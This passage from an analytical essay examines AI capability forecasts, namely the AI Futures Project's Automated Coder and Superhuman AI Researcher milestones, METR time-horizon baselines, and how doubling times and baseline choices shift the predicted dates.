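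The lab also had to leave out 8 of 38 tests, mainly ones that are easy for people but hard for AI. When it included them, the average human ranked above the domain experts. People without specialist training had mostly taken common-sense tests, where they did well, while the experts had taken difficult science tests. A single scale can't rank both groups properly unless some people take both kinds of test.

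### The date of an "Automated Coder"

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The scenario's coding milestone was a "superhuman coder", but the group's later forecasts use an "Automated Coder". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

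In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved the median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the estimated doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4. Another was that, after seeing how capable Claude Opus 4.6 was, Kokotajlo lowered the estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one.

A simple calculation separates these two changes, assuming a constant doubling time, a working year of 2,000 hours, and an 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 of 2.4 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

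| 80% horizon required | Months needed if it doubles every 5.5 months | Months needed if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 34 | 24 |
| One year | 53 | 39 |
| Three years | 62 | 45 |

Lowering the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by six to nine months, while the shorter doubling time brings it forward by more than a year. The group's own dates are earlier because its model allows growth to accelerate.

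The definition also doesn't specify whose year of work counts. The engineers the company would lay off know its code, as the maintainers in METR's experiment know theirs. If a year of their work would take METR's contractors 5 to 18 years, the milestone would arrive 9 to 17 months later with a four-month doubling time. If newcomers need only a few extra weeks to learn the code, the delay would be negligible.

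By August, the forecasters were unsure which time horizon would be enough for the milestone, or whether any finite one would be (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. This method compares the engineers' work with and without AI, so it doesn't depend on how fast contractors work, but the engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them.

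In November the group focused on a more demanding milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had recently put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%, but now every member of the team thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

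METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the main reason Kokotajlo's forecast moved by around a year. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning.

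### When the shifts are small

Forecasters can reply that errors like these matter less when AI is improving quickly. When the horizon doubled every seven months, using contractors who were 5 to 18 times too slow as the baseline shifted a forecast by 16 to 29 months. The same error shifts it by 8 to 15 months with a 3.6-month doubling time, and would shift it by 5 to 8 months if the doubling time fell to two months.

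Other uncertainties often affect forecasts at least as much as the choice of baseline. For the Superhuman AI Researcher alone, Lifland and colleagues' methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted, and the forecasters later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the rapid progress predicted for 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

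A stricter milestone also adds little time if AI speeds up its own development. In November the forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They expect AI to go from replacing the best AI researchers to outperforming top experts in nearly everything so quickly that the choice between these milestones may not change the date much.

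The reply is convincing when the error is constant and the trend is fast, but weaker when the people being compared are far apart on the capability scale, as domain experts and top performers are. It also fails if measured progress doesn't carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those companies see in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. With a 3.6-month doubling time, those gaps equal 18 or 19 months of progress.

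Some of this gap could come from the choice of baseline. If OpenAI measures tasks by how long its own staff would take, and outside contractors would take 5 to 18 times as long, the remaining gap is only two- to sevenfold. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which a constant difference between contractors and staff can't explain. If the growth continues, AI is improving more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks, and the delay will keep getting longer.
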